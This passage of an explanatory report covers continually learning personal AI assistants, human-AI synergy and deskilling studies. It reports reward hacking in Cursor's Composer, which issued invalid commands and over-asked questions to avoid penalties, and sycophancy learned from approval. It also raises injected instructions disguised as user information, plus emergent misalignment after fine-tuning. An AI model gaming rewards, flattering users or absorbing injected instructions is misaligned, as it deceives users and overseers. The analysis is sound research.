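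The written descriptions worked better than raw examples, and for summaries they used fewer than half as many tokens. However, CIPHER still did much worse than a system given the true preference. Applying a single preference to every document produced worse summaries than learning nothing, even when the system kept revising that preference. The lawyer's assistant would make the same mistake if it noticed that she writes bluntly to colleagues and began writing bluntly to judges.

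The tests with people were small. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and a majority preferred CIPHER's to those based on past edits in 73% of cases. Three others edited summaries to match a stated preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a model that was given the preference directly. Because the researchers supplied the preferences, these tests don't show whether CIPHER can discover what a real person likes.

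An advantage of storing preferences as text is that users can read and change them. If a lawyer finds "prefers blunt openings" in her saved preferences, she can add "except in court documents".

Stored text also goes out of date. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that update facts about a user, let old memories fade, or record feedback with the context it applied to. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), the agent keeps an explicit memory of preferences and revises it when, for instance, the user's favourite drink changes. Letting memories fade is riskier than revising them, because some facts still matter after years without a mention. The lawyer's assistant, for example, should not forget a former client whom she is not allowed to act against.

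### Training the weights for one person

Notes take up space in the prompt, and some habits are hard to describe in them. Changing the model's weights avoids both problems. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this while the user works. A separate model reads each of the user's replies and judges whether the assistant's previous answer succeeded. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the model also condenses it into a hint. The system then works out how the assistant would have answered with the hint in its prompt, and trains it to answer that way without the hint.

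Wang and colleagues simulated three users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions until the assistant's first answer satisfied the user three sessions in a row. In each of those sessions, the assistant had to give that answer before the user mentioned the preference. The table gives averages over the three users, with two commercial-style memory tools, Mem0 and Cognee, for comparison.

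| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, trained on votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weights, trained on votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Weights, trained on hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was faster only when the users shared a model. With separate models, the arrangement closest to a personal assistant, it was no better than keeping notes. The student's preference took 19.2 sessions to learn with separate models, compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Each of the three preferences could also be written in one sentence, so a user could have typed it into a settings box instead of needing 15 sessions.

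*Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the weights overnight. A small model fails at most complicated tasks, which leaves few successes to reinforce, so a stronger model rewrites the day's attempts into working ones. These are run to check them, and the small model is trained to imitate them. In a second stage, the small model tries the tasks again. The stronger model replaces the first faulty action, the small model continues from there, and training favours whichever attempts succeed.

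The test covered four simulated days of personal-assistant tasks, with training after each of the first three. The score multiplied three measures: how much of a task the assistant completed, how few steps it wasted and how well it followed three of the user's preferences. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 40.8 out of 100 after this training, compared with about 21 for each of two memory methods and 21.8 for OpenClaw-RL. The two larger models beat the best alternative method by smaller margins, 9.4 and 7.0 points. After the third round of training, the smallest model still scored 45.4 on the first day's tasks, so it showed no sign of serious forgetting.

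It is less clear how much the model learned about its user. It scored 39.3 when the prompt contained no hint of the preferences, almost as high as when the prompt stated one. But the memory methods didn't lose points without hints either, and one gained slightly. The checks and rewards used in training also covered only the visible task, not the hidden preferences. The model may mainly have become better at using the tools, which would help any user. Liu and colleagues simulated only one user. Training two copies for users with opposite preferences, then swapping the copies, would show how much of the gain was specific to each user.

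OpenClaw-RL's poor score in this test suggests that changing the weights is not enough by itself, and that the quality of the training examples matters more. Good examples take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues used 12.3 hours of processor time a day for their smallest model, or about an hour and a half on eight data-centre processors, and 20.9 hours of processor time for their largest.

### Choosing where to store what the assistant learns

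| | Retrieved notes | Written preferences | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can affect the next request | Can affect the next request, after extra calls to the model | Takes effect after training, which may run in the background or overnight |
| Cost | Longer prompts every time | Up to three extra model calls per request in CIPHER | Processor time for training, but no longer prompts |
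| Forgetting | Notes survive, but a search can miss them | Merging can lose details and exceptions | New training can overwrite old skills |
| Privacy | The store contains the user's own words | The summary still reveals habits | Training needs the user's data and can leave traces of it |
| Inspecting and undoing | Read or delete a note | Read or rewrite a sentence | Restore an earlier copy and lose everything learned since |

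Weights are easier to interpret than the table may suggest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). An AI investigator that could see the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as one that could only question the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

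That might help the lawyer see what her assistant has learned, but it might also help a thief who copies the model learn about her clients. The study used deliberately narrow training sets, such as documents containing false facts, not personal records. Mixing in ordinary training text removed most of the traces, which would protect her privacy but make the model harder to inspect.

For now, text is better for storing facts and rules that the user may want to correct, such as a judge's page limit. Weights are more promising for skills and for a style that nobody can describe fully, but there is still only weak evidence that they capture an individual's style better than notes do.

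### One model that learns from everyone

Many systems learn from users without learning about any one of them. Jin and colleagues used the WildChat conversations to train a single model in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer based on the user's follow-up message, and training favored the rewrite over the original. In the second, which also works when the user gives no feedback, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a scoring model given a summary of that user's past preferences picked the best and worst for training.

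An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the two trained versions won 52.0% and 51.3%. Ten people preferred the trained versions to the untrained model 73% to 74% of the time. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 users.

A shared model still has to allow for differences between people. Jin and colleagues found that about 60% of a sample of WildChat users preferred expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers that beginners could follow. They trained on a fixed set of past conversations, so they did not test a model that keeps learning as people use it.

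The company Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, does run such a system. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it to make suggestions only when they are likely to be welcome. In a simplified version of the rule, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

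0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion when p is above 25% and by staying silent when p is lower. This is a form of Horvitz's threshold, but the model doesn't have to calculate p explicitly because it learns from experience which situations lead to reward.

The training method requires data from the current version of the model, because a new version makes different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects responses and prepares the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a short period yields plenty of data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while being interrupted less often.

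Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that they can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. These gains are small, but research in this area rarely measures results from real people at work.

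Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward did nothing to limit them, and the number of edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward.

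An assistant that offers unrequested help can go wrong in a similar way. Coco, the system in *Deep Personalization* (2026), runs on the user's device, watches the screen and learns from whether the user accepts its suggestions. If it were corrected only by rejections, it could learn to make fewer suggestions, and would then receive less feedback showing that it was making too few. Coco therefore also looks for signs in the user's later behaviour that help would have been welcome, and counts its earlier failure to offer help as a mistake. The paper acknowledges that these signs indicate opportunities to help but do not confirm what the user wanted.

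### A faster exchange, without lasting learning

Users can only teach an assistant what they can communicate to it. Most voice assistants wait for the user to finish speaking and take in nothing new while they answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, from May 2026, describes a model that handles audio, video and text together, alternating between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output. A lawyer could interrupt it with "no, the other precedent" and it could change course at once. A slower model works in the background on searches and harder reasoning, and the fast model brings the results into the conversation.

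| Test | Interaction model | Best fast rival | Best slower rival that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before taking its turn | 0.40 seconds | 0.57 seconds | 0.94 seconds |
| Coping with interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Following instructions in a spoken conversation | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 |
| Answering questions about live video | 54.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 |
| Following written instructions | 89.7 | 89.6 | 95.2 |

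The model was clearly ahead on timing and interruptions, but slower models were better at following instructions. Thinking Machines Lab admits that long sessions are a problem because audio and video quickly fill the model's working memory. The system also needs a good internet connection, and the lab's larger models are still too slow for this use. According to *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), the lab has not disclosed the training data and methods, or how much of a conversation the model can hold.

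None of this is continual learning. The model can use a correction for the rest of the session, but the lab describes no way to save it for the next one. Yet the lab writes in its manifesto that it wants people to train their own values into a model's weights. Sleep-Time Training, by contrast, changes the weights overnight but doesn't speed up conversation during the day. Faster conversation could give a learning system more signals to learn from, such as a hesitation or a change of tone, though these are at least as ambiguous as a deleted citation.

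### Gwern's guardian angels

Gwern argued earlier that agents would outcompete tools because people slow tools down. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), he accepts that pressure and proposes agents that imitate one person's values and preferences. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. An hour spent correcting a frozen model is wasted, because its weights never change.
2. Notes in a prompt mostly help a model find a solution that it has already learned, and no prompt can hold everything relevant about a person.
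3. Therefore the model should keep training on its user's writing and corrections, a technique called dynamic evaluation.
4. It should also ask about the decisions it is least sure of and train on the answers, so that its questions become fewer and harder.
5. The user can then concentrate on what is worth doing, and leave the work to the agents.

Gwern considers low-latency voice a distraction. He argues that if a decision is simple enough to settle in quick conversation, a good personal model should already be able to predict the answer. His argument depends on users knowing what they want before the work begins. Thinking Machines Lab assumes that people usually can't specify their requirements in advance and have to work them out along the way. A lawyer who discovers how much risk she will accept only when she reads a draft would benefit from quick exchanges, however good her personal model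 was.

Gwern thinks that using large models and mixing a little old data into the training largely solves catastrophic forgetting. He is more worried that fine-tuned models often fail to apply what they have learned. A model can draw on a fact in its prompt for any question, but it may recall the same fact from its weights only when the question resembles the training text. He proposes having the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about its user's data, and training it on those too.

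He estimates that dynamic evaluation costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and suggests designing for a budget of over $1,000 a month. The proposal is largely untested. In summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype based on his own writing. He has founded a company to develop the idea, so he has a financial interest in it.

He aims to increase his output a hundredfold, to between one and three worthwhile essays a day. The model would write almost all of the text, and he would spend up to 160 minutes reading, criticising and spot-checking each essay. He calls this amplification because the aims and standards would still be his. On Feng and colleagues' scale, however, he would be close to an approver, and the system would have far more autonomy than the lawyer's assistant. He might endorse the essays without understanding them as well as if he had written them.

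Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *Guardian Angels*. One asked what such a model should do for someone addicted to sports betting. It could find her better odds or help her stop, and both would serve something she wants. Training on her behaviour can't settle which to do, because the question is whether the model should support that behaviour. Another reader pointed out that copying a person's preferences doesn't necessarily produce an ally. If the lawyer wants to be the best advocate in her firm, a model that copied her ambition exactly would aim to be the best advocate itself.

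Gwern speculates that a personal model would resist malicious instructions hidden in emails, because it would have no reason to obey strangers. A reader replied that attackers would disguise their instructions as information about the user's personality. Continual training could make such an attack worse, because a model that trains on the false information could keep it for months, while a frozen model loses it when the conversation ends.

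### How learning from users goes wrong

Like other assistants trained on approval, an assistant that learns from its user's reactions has an incentive to flatter. Wang and colleagues' test with a simulated teacher illustrates how easily this could happen. Comments counted as friendly if they used phrases such as "well done!", regardless of whether the student's work was good, and the assistant learned to satisfy the teacher in about 11 sessions. One commenter on *Guardian Angels* had tried fine-tuning models to match their own behaviour, and found no way to do this without making the models sycophantic. That is only an anecdote, but the usual measures would not detect the problem, because flattered users make fewer edits and complaints. Researchers could test for it directly by planting an error in a user's draft and checking whether the assistant still points it out after months of personal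 training.

Old preferences can persist for a related reason. CIPHER stores its current description again whenever the user makes few edits. If the lawyer is tired and lets a draft through, the lack of edits counts as confirmation, and later drafts are more likely to follow the same description. She can at least find the sentence describing the old preference and delete it. If the system learned by changing the model's weights, she would have to retrain it through corrections, and nobody yet knows how many that would take. Liu and colleagues' experiment could not measure this because their simulated user's preferences never changed.

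Careless feedback can cancel most of the benefit of learning. When Jin and colleagues trained on rewritten answers without filtering out bad data, the model improved by only 2.5 points on their test of real users' requests, compared with 23.4 points with filtering. The unfiltered data contained poor prompts, harmful feedback and complaints that contradicted the original request. This was ordinary noise, and someone who set out to poison the data could presumably do more damage. When several people share a model, one user's feedback also changes the answers the others receive.

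Filtering has a particular drawback for personal assistants. Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from common expectations as a kind of noise, but a personal assistant most needs to learn its user's unusual preferences, since a standard model already handles the common ones. A filter that protects a shared model from odd requests might therefore prevent a personal one from learning what its user wants.

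Retraining can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with crimes. Gao and colleagues gave this as one reason to leave the weights frozen, but they did not test how much safety a personalised model loses. Gwern, who favours changing the weights, acknowledges that even fine-tuning on helpful examples may cause "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

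Cursor runs a set of tests on each new version of Composer before releasing it, which is practical because one version serves many users. If a million people each had a model that retrained overnight, somebody would have to run a million sets of tests every morning. An automatic test could check that each model still refused dangerous requests, but it would need information about each user to distinguish a fault from a behavior the user had taught the model.

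## Whether people do better with AI, and what happens to their own skill

To find out whether an assistant has amplified its user's intelligence, researchers can't just test the assistant. They need to answer three questions, and the answers often differ: whether the user does better with the assistant than without it, whether the two together do better than the better of them alone (called synergy), and what the user can do later without the assistant.

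Suppose the lawyer has to judge whether each of 100 older cases still binds the court. Alone she gets 70 right, and the assistant alone gets 90. When she sees its answers and makes the final decision, she gets 85. The assistant has helped her, but she would have gotten five more right by accepting all its answers. She might have corrected 3 of its 10 mistakes and replaced 8 of its right answers with wrong ones (90 + 3 − 8 = 85).

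The pair could have done much better. If her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, both are wrong on only about 3 cases in 100 (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get the other 97 right. Synergy therefore requires partners who make different mistakes and some way of telling who is right.

The score of 85 also doesn't measure her own skill. A year later, without the assistant, she might score 78 because she learned from its answers, or 60 because she stopped reading the cases.

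Which scores a firm should compare depends on whether it can automate the task. If the law requires a lawyer to decide, raising her score from 70 to 85 with AI is a clear gain. If the firm may automate the task, it should compare her 85 with the 90 the AI scores alone. If she has to answer a judge's questions at a hearing, her unaided score also matters.

### The average experiment

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed every difference in standard deviations so that results from different scales could be combined. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

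The pair fell 0.27 short of the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in.

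Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people were better, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments produced both results with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right and the pair got 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% and the pair got 69%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review, and those who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust the AI.

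Most of those experiments used simple classifiers, so the result might not have applied to language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis with only studies of generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
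| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effects behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two reviews found the same pattern, even though they share almost no studies. The figures don't show that synergy has become rarer, because their margins of error overlap and the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Researchers seldom test for synergy. Of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 review, fewer than one in ten came with a measurement of the AI alone.

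The newer review also found more synergy where people and AI divided the work. This agrees with a suggestion in the 2024 review, which found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks to each partner in advance. But the studies in which they divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and the reviewers treat this result as something to test in further experiments. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents could also have affected the numbers.

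### Advice, conversation and separate judgments

In medical diagnosis, how doctors work with AI can matter a lot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

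*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured arrangement on the same cases. The clinician and a version of GPT-4 each analysed the case, then the system listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either score with AI help. The redesign probably turned a negligible benefit into a clear one, but the trial gives no evidence that clinicians using the AI did better than the AI alone.

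The same trial found that a partnership can lose its advantage when the AI sees the person's answer first. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when the clinician went first, it had access to the clinician's answers. In a sample of those cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the AI copies the clinician's diagnoses, it can't correct their mistakes, and the lawyer would have the same problem if she told her assistant her view before asking for its analysis.

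Other clinical results resemble those from the hotel reviews. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgments by clinicians in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies of language models that met their criteria. In the studies that made the comparison, clinicians working with a model did not consistently beat the model alone.

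The best recent evidence of synergy comes from a study of people answering questions in conversation with a model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone and then others with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. With either model, the pair did better than the person or the model alone. The gap between the two models was 32 points when they worked alone, but only about six when they worked with people.

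People improved even on questions the AI could not solve, so they weren't simply copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not reply. They gained where the AI was right, but did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. This suggests that being able to argue with an AI protects people from its mistakes, but the two datasets also differed in their tasks and AI systems, so the comparison is not a clean test.

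Combining the separate judgments of people and AI can sometimes improve accuracy even when they don't interact. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of either kind alone because people and machines made different mistakes. But averaging in less accurate judgments helps only if they add information that the more accurate ones lack. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in forecasting which new ventures would succeed, in which combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's was no better than using the model's alone.

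### Who gains most

Riedl and Weidmann also separated skill at answering questions alone from skill at answering them with AI. People who did better alone tended to do better with AI, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.34 (0.64 in a subgroup whose solo skill they could measure more precisely). Weaker participants gained most from AI, and the spread in ability shrank by 59%.

In one study, people did better with AI when their messages took account of what information it had and lacked. The researchers used language models to score each message for signs of this, and the scores predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. When someone's score rose from one question to the next, the AI's replies also tended to improve. However, a clear request may get a better reply even if its writer never imagined the AI's perspective, so the study can't establish that imagining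 it caused the better results.

An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, doubts that AI will narrow the gap between novices and experts in harder work. He argues that AI lifts novices to a competent standard on routine tasks with known solutions, where experts have already reached that standard, but that only experts can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one on complicated tasks. He cites a study of 758 consultants, in which those who relied on AI for a task beyond its abilities did worse than those who worked unaided. He also cites METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025, who took longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

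The two accounts are compatible if they differ because some answers are easier to check than others. Riedl and Weidmann found the largest benefits on their hardest questions, but even those had about four options and one right answer, so their results may not extend to choosing a line of argument for an appeal. An's evidence is much weaker because it consists of informal observations of about 10 to 20 colleagues.

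### Stronger models and the lesson of chess

In chess teams that pair people with computers, the stronger partner has already changed. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines. The former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process (quoted in *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan, 2024).

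The lesson did not last, because engines improved until people added little beyond preparing openings, as Gwern described. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) calls this a moving boundary. As engines improve, a human contribution that once helped can become redundant or harmful. People may find another way to help at a different stage of the work, but there is no guarantee that such a stage will always exist.

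*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. In its model, the two have partly overlapping information. Once the AI is good enough to pass a first threshold, its advice helps the person. Above a second, higher threshold, the AI does better alone, because the person uses its advice imperfectly. The pair outperforms both only between these thresholds, and this range narrows as the overlap grows. If the overlap is small enough, even a weak AI helps, and only the upper threshold remains.

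In chess, everything relevant is on the board, so a strong engine has all the information its human partner has. The lawyer knows things that her assistant may not, such as how much risk her client can bear. Her contribution should therefore stay useful for longer than the chess player's, unless she or the client shares that information with the assistant. But she has little private information about whether 100 published cases still bind the court, so on that task she is in much the same position as the chess player.

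Recent studies fit this picture fairly well. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* cites a coding benchmark in which an agent alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with the agent solved 31.11%. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-science competition in which the top human teams beat every AI that worked alone, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. However, this compares the best of many teams with a few AI systems. Claude Opus 4.7 finished somewhat above the middle of the field in some subjects, and newer models have since replaced it.

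Medicine seems to be moving the other way. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases, and physicians in 55%. In a medical journal article summarised by Epocrates, Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians working with AI in five kinds of cognitive task. This is a forecast, but the clinical reanalysis already found that AI alone did better than the human-AI pair in all six of its settings.

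So far, stronger models have made people better at many tasks, but the average pair of person and AI still does no better than the better of the two alone. Stronger models have also raised the score that a pair has to beat. Because peer review takes time, the models in the published experiments were well behind those of late 2026. Newer models probably help people more than the reviews suggest, but they also leave fewer tasks on which a person improves the machine's answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where the AI is already the stronger decision-maker, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

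### What people can do afterwards

None of these scores measures deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after relying on a machine. The best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors then used the system for some examinations but not others.

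The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be chance.

Deskilling may not explain the whole decline. The study covered 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have fallen out of the habit of searching as carefully, which they could perhaps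 recover faster than a lost skill.

A randomised experiment in a Turkish high school gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Some had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, which would solve a problem if they asked. The rest had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions that included teachers' solutions and hints and told it to guide students without giving away the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

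| | Practice score, compared with students without AI | Exam score without AI, compared with the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat interface | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who used the ordinary interface did better while they had the AI but worse once they lost it, and they did not notice that they had learned less. The tutor prevented this harm, but the huge advantage it gave students in practice did not carry over to the exam. Both products would have looked successful to a designer who checked only practice scores.

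Adults learning on the job can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the work significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

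*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) also provides field evidence of lasting gains, from more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats. According to An's summary, productivity rose by 14% on average and by 34% among the least skilled. Outages made it possible to test what the agents had learned. Without the AI, they still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, and the gains were largest among those who had used it longest and followed its suggestions most closely.

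The game of Go offers evidence over a longer period. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves from professional games played since 1950. The quality of players' unaided moves improved markedly after AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016. Because professionals could not use a machine during games, they had a strong reason to study how machines played.

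These results differ partly because of what people did while using the AI. The support agents read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, so they saw hundreds of examples of good replies. Many of the students could skip the step they were supposed to be learning. Similarly, an assistant that lists the decisive issues in an appeal before the lawyer has read the file lets her skip finding them herself. If it waits for her list and then points out what she missed, she still practises, though the work takes longer. Incentives matter too. A lawyer who expects a judge's questions has more reason to study the assistant's work than a student who only wants to finish the exercise.

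### Attempts to measure amplification

If a system can raise performance and lower skill at the same time, a single score can't show whether it amplifies anyone. One early proposal was to compare how much cognitive work each partner does:

augmentation factor = machine's cognitive work / person's cognitive work

The factor is the assistant's work divided by the person's, so a person working alone has a factor of 0. If the lawyer does 10 units of work and her assistant does 30, the factor is 3. If she does 1 unit and it does 39, the factor is 39. When she does nothing, the factor is undefined, and there is no human left to augment. The factor can't be used to distinguish augmentation from autonomy, because it is highest when the assistant does nearly all the work.

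Fulbright, who had proposed the factor, concluded in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (2022) that it was useless in practice because cognitive work is hard to measure. He suggested judging results instead, by how often people produce the kind of answer wanted and how rarely they produce other kinds. He tried this with 46 students, who had ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from damaging a shooting range's grass. Students who received lists of hints did 74% better on the first measure and 27% better on the second. But the hints came from a catalogue of patented ideas, not from an AI, and Fulbright chose them to steer students towards the answers he would count as successes.

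A more complete proposal comes from Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*. They say that a system amplifies its user only if the pair beats both partners and the user's unaided ability does not decline. Their three main measures are:

- amplification index = (pair's score − better solo score) / better solo score
- dependency ratio = AI's solo score / pair's score
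- drift rate = change in the person's unaided score / time elapsed

For the lawyer who scored 70 alone and 85 with an assistant that scored 90, the amplification index is −0.06 and the dependency ratio is 1.06. She does better with the assistant than alone, but because the index is negative, the assistant does not amplify her by this standard. If her unaided score falls from 70 to 66 in a year, her drift rate is −4 points a year.

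The index and the drift rate closely match the questions about synergy and later skill, and a firm could calculate both if it sometimes tested its lawyers without AI. The dependency ratio is less useful because it doesn't measure who did what. If a lawyer and the assistant would each score 80 alone, and they score 80 together, the ratio is 1 even if the lawyer did all the work.

Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only on simulated workers, partly to avoid exposing real people to deskilling. The workers learned a lot from tasks they did themselves and little from tasks they gave to an AI, and their skills faded as they relied on it. The index was never positive in 2,640 combinations of settings, because under the model's rules a worker who used the AI produced roughly what the AI would have produced alone. When Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill improve the AI's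 output, the index was positive in 46% of 1,215 runs, though never when the AI was 90% reliable. The simulation clarifies what amplification requires but can't show how often real partnerships meet those requirements.

It also shows a weakness in the drift rate. Workers who delegated everything ended up with very little skill, yet their average drift at the end was close to zero, about the same as for workers who delegated half their tasks, because they had already lost nearly all the skill they could lose. An employer who began testing staff several years after introducing AI could wrongly conclude that their skills were stable. The drift rate therefore needs a starting score from before the AI was introduced.

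### Partners that both keep learning

Hardly any of this evidence concerns a machine that learns from its user. The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial worked for an hour, and the students in Turkey had four sessions. The colonoscopy study lasted longer, but doctors did not train the system as they used it. Riedl and Weidmann interpret their results as a sign that people adapt to current models but the models don't yet adapt to them. Studies in which both the person and the machine adapted, including those of prosthesis users who learned to anticipate their arm's switches, have had few participants.

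The main gap is therefore the lack of a study that follows many people and their learning assistants for months. It would have to test each person and each assistant alone, as well as together. Suppose the lawyer starts at 70 alone, her assistant at 80 and the two together at 82, and six months later the pair scores 92. If the assistant now scores 92 alone and she scores 60, the assistant does just as well without her, and her own skill has declined. If she scores 85 alone, she has learned a great deal. If neither has improved alone, the gain must come from how they work together, which the Alberta group calls communicative capital.

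Researchers could check the last explanation by having users swap assistants. If the lawyer's score drops when she works with a colleague's assistant, and the colleague's drops with hers, the lost points came from the partnership. Researchers would also need a group whose assistants did not learn, to measure how much people improve just by getting used to an assistant. Changes in the underlying models would make such a study harder. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon would double about three times in a year, so by the end of a year-long study many firms would have replaced the assistant being tested.

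## Policies for steering AI towards augmentation

Employers choose most of the AI that people use at work, and when comparing costs they have little reason to consider what their staff will be able to do without it next year. Partly for this reason, some economists argue that markets supply too little augmentation and that governments could correct this. Critics doubt that anyone can predict which AI will help workers.

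### Why markets might favour replacement

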